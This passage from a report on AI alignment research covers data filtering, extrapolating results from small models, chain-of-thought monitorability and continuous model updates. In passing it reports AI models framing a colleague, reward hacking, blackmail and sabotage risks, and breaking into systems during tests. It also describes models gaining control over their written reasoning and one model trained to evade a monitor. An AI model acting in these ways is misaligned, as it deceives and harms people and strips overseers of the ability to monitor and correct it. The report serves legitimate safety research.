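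On ordinary tests, filtering suppressed the dangerous knowledge about as well as the best post-training methods, with no measured loss of other abilities. But when O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology texts, the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the models with post-training safeguards. A developer that imitated filtering by making a finished model forget the same material would have missed this advantage.

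Filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in their prompt. Filtering may also work better for removing knowledge than for changing behaviour. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, removing most discussion of AI helped much less than adding good examples. Adding data also has the advantage that a developer can test it in days on an existing model.

Developers can sometimes compare two filters without repeating most of the run. The stronger and weaker filters in O'Brien and colleagues' study handled pretraining data identically and differed only in the last 50 billion tokens. A developer could therefore pretrain once with the strong filter, then train a separate copy of the model on each version of those last tokens. This helps with choosing how strict to be late in training, but not with deciding whether to filter the bulk of the data.

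### Extrapolating from smaller models

Small models make full pretraining experiments practical, but these experiments use far less compute than a frontier run. Training a model in either pretraining study took about 2 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A hypothetical frontier run of 10²⁷ operations is about 44,000 times as large.

One way to bridge the gap is to train models of several sizes, measure the effect of a fix at each size and extend the trend. Suppose a developer trains models with 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations and fits a straight line to the rate of misbehaviour against x, the base-10 logarithm of computation. The standard error of the predicted rate is:

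s × √(1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here s is the standard error of each measurement, n is the number of models and x̄ is the average logarithm of their operation counts. If each measurement has a standard error of 2 percentage points, the prediction for 10²⁷ operations has a standard error of about 7 points, so its 95 percent interval extends about 14 points in each direction. Adding models with 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations narrows the interval to about 5 points in each direction. Training all five models would take 1.1 percent of the full run's computation.

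Chance differences between runs can make the prediction much less accurate. The two runs in which the model framed a colleague in 65 and 39 percent of trials suggest a standard deviation of about 18 points, although two runs are too few to estimate it well. With one run at each of the three smallest sizes, the prediction would then have a standard error of more than 60 points, which would make it useless. About 80 runs per size would bring the error at each size back to 2 points and still use less than 1 percent of the full run's computation, which a large company could afford.

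Repetition doesn't help if the trend isn't a straight line. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten, said in the same conversation that a model's success rate on a single task can jump from 0.5 to 90 percent during RL. The average over dozens of tasks still rises smoothly because the jumps come at different times. Many alignment faults are more like a single task than an average, so a steady trend in overall misbehaviour could hide a sudden rise in blackmail or sabotage.

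The experiments on reward hacking give examples of effects that changed with the model:

- The synthetic documents about loopholes, before any RL, raised overall misalignment in the larger model of each family (32 and 120 billion parameters) but not in the smaller one (7 and 20 billion). A test on the small models alone would have missed the effect.
- Anthropic had found no such increase in its own model, so the effect doesn't simply appear above a certain size.
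- When Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with the prompt, misalignment rose in the three smaller models and fell in the largest.

Size may not be the cause in every case, since the Olmo and GPT-OSS models also differed in their earlier training. A developer should get more reliable results by testing small versions of its own model, trained with the same data and methods.

Other findings have held across model sizes. Claude's remedies for ten alignment failures also worked on models larger than those it had used. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that larger open models were somewhat better at controlling what their written reasoning showed, although the effect levelled off among the largest. None of these studies predicted a rate of misbehaviour at frontier scale and then checked it, which would be a much stricter test.

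Tice and colleagues also did not measure how the effect of alignment data varies with model size, since all their models had 6.9 billion parameters. They cite evidence that tendencies from pretraining become harder to change as models and datasets grow. If that is right, small experiments underestimate both the benefit of good pretraining data and the difficulty of correcting the effects of bad data afterwards.

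Developers can also look for evidence in the full-scale models they have already trained. After its models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic compared its production models and found that biased reasoning had become less common over time. It thinks updated RL tasks and alignment training were responsible, and has some evidence for this. The comparison needs no extra training and uses full-scale models, but each new model differs from the last in many ways, and Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause. A small experiment lets researchers change one thing at a time, but they can't be sure the result applies to the large model.

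### When pretraining determines the behaviour

Some properties of a model are largely in place before post-training begins. One that matters for monitoring is how much the model can do without writing down its reasoning.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, examined how each stage of training at OpenAI affects how easily a model's written reasoning can be monitored. Pretraining mainly aims to reduce perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. As a base model's perplexity falls, the model gets better at solving problems without written reasoning. Some architecture changes also improve this ability. RL and training on model-generated data can improve a model's ability to control what its written reasoning shows. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor,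 but they expect monitoring to become harder as models become more capable.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of the link with perplexity and called on all frontier developers to publish their own figures. The post also discusses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is reportedly a looped transformer. Such a model passes text through the same layers several times, so it can do more work before it writes anything.

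Post-training can encourage a model to write down its reasoning, but the model can still reason without doing so. Removing that ability entirely would probably require a base model that predicts text less well or a less efficient architecture, and either would make the model less competitive. To fully test such a change, a developer would need a new pretraining run.

The link with perplexity also allows earlier testing, because developers can measure a base model's perplexity, and its performance without written reasoning, before they begin RL. On Beam's schedule, they would know after 26 days instead of 54 that the finished model was likely to be hard to monitor. Smaller models with the same architecture could give an even earlier warning.

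Rewards may still make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose an extra stage of post-training that rewards written reasoning for how much information it gives about the model's output. The reward doesn't involve a monitor, so the model isn't learning to fool one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that earlier training had taught to evade a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. The extra stage also made unsafe answers easier to predict in models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded.

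A developer could test this fix quickly on a finished model. But Bakker and Anwar mainly reversed damage from later training, which is probably easier than changing how a model uses an ability it gained in pretraining. A model that can solve a problem without writing out any reasoning might also learn to write informative reasoning about its answer while leaving out how it reached that answer.

Research on how RL affects written reasoning shows how quickly a result can become outdated. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that RL at the frontier scale of the time didn't appear to make models harder to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models' control over their reasoning fell quickly with more post-training, which is good for monitoring. By November, Wang and colleagues had found that RL can increase that control. The studies used different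 models and measures, so they may not contradict each other. But a developer that had relied on the March result might have expected longer RL to make its next model easier to monitor.

Even a full-scale run reveals only the faults that someone tests for. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had unusually strong control over its written reasoning, which nobody knew at release because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet. Researchers could discover this later without new training because the model was still available. Developers who keep old models and checkpoints can therefore apply each new evaluation to past runs.

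### Continuous updating

Small, frequent updates to one model could replace some of the long runs. O'Neill gave the example of Composer, a coding model from the company Cursor. Every five hours, Cursor evaluates the latest version on an internal benchmark, then deploys it if it has improved and discards it if it hasn't. At this pace, a developer could try 432 updates in the 90 days that one long run might take.

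Each of these five-hour updates can show whether a small change to the data or rewards improves a score, but not how the model would behave after months of training with that change. Running so many trials also produces false successes. If 5 percent of useless updates appeared to work by chance, 432 of them would produce about 22 false successes.

The updates also interfere with one another. O'Neill said that after hundreds of small updates for a single company or task, a model starts to lose general skills it learned earlier. This happens with both supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation, in which the model makes attempts and learns from a stronger model's feedback on them. At one update every five hours, a model would reach 200 updates in about six weeks. It could lose an alignment fix this way, so the developer would have to keep testing for old faults as well as new ones.

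RL updates change the parameters very little, so they preserve earlier skills better but add little new knowledge. RL may therefore work well for adjusting how a model uses what it already knows, but poorly for correcting a gap in its pretraining.

Millidge sees a basic conflict between learning new things and retaining what was already learned. He said that progress eventually levels off if a developer trains the same base model indefinitely, which is why developers still train new ones. They then have to test their old fixes again on each new base model.

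The three researchers in the conversation, including John Schulman, expect the interval between new versions to shrink from three months to a week, then a day and eventually an hour. Schulman also said post-training teams need many people because humans have to judge how a model should behave in so many situations. If that remains true, training could become fast enough to test a fix every hour while people still need days to decide whether they want the resulting behaviour.
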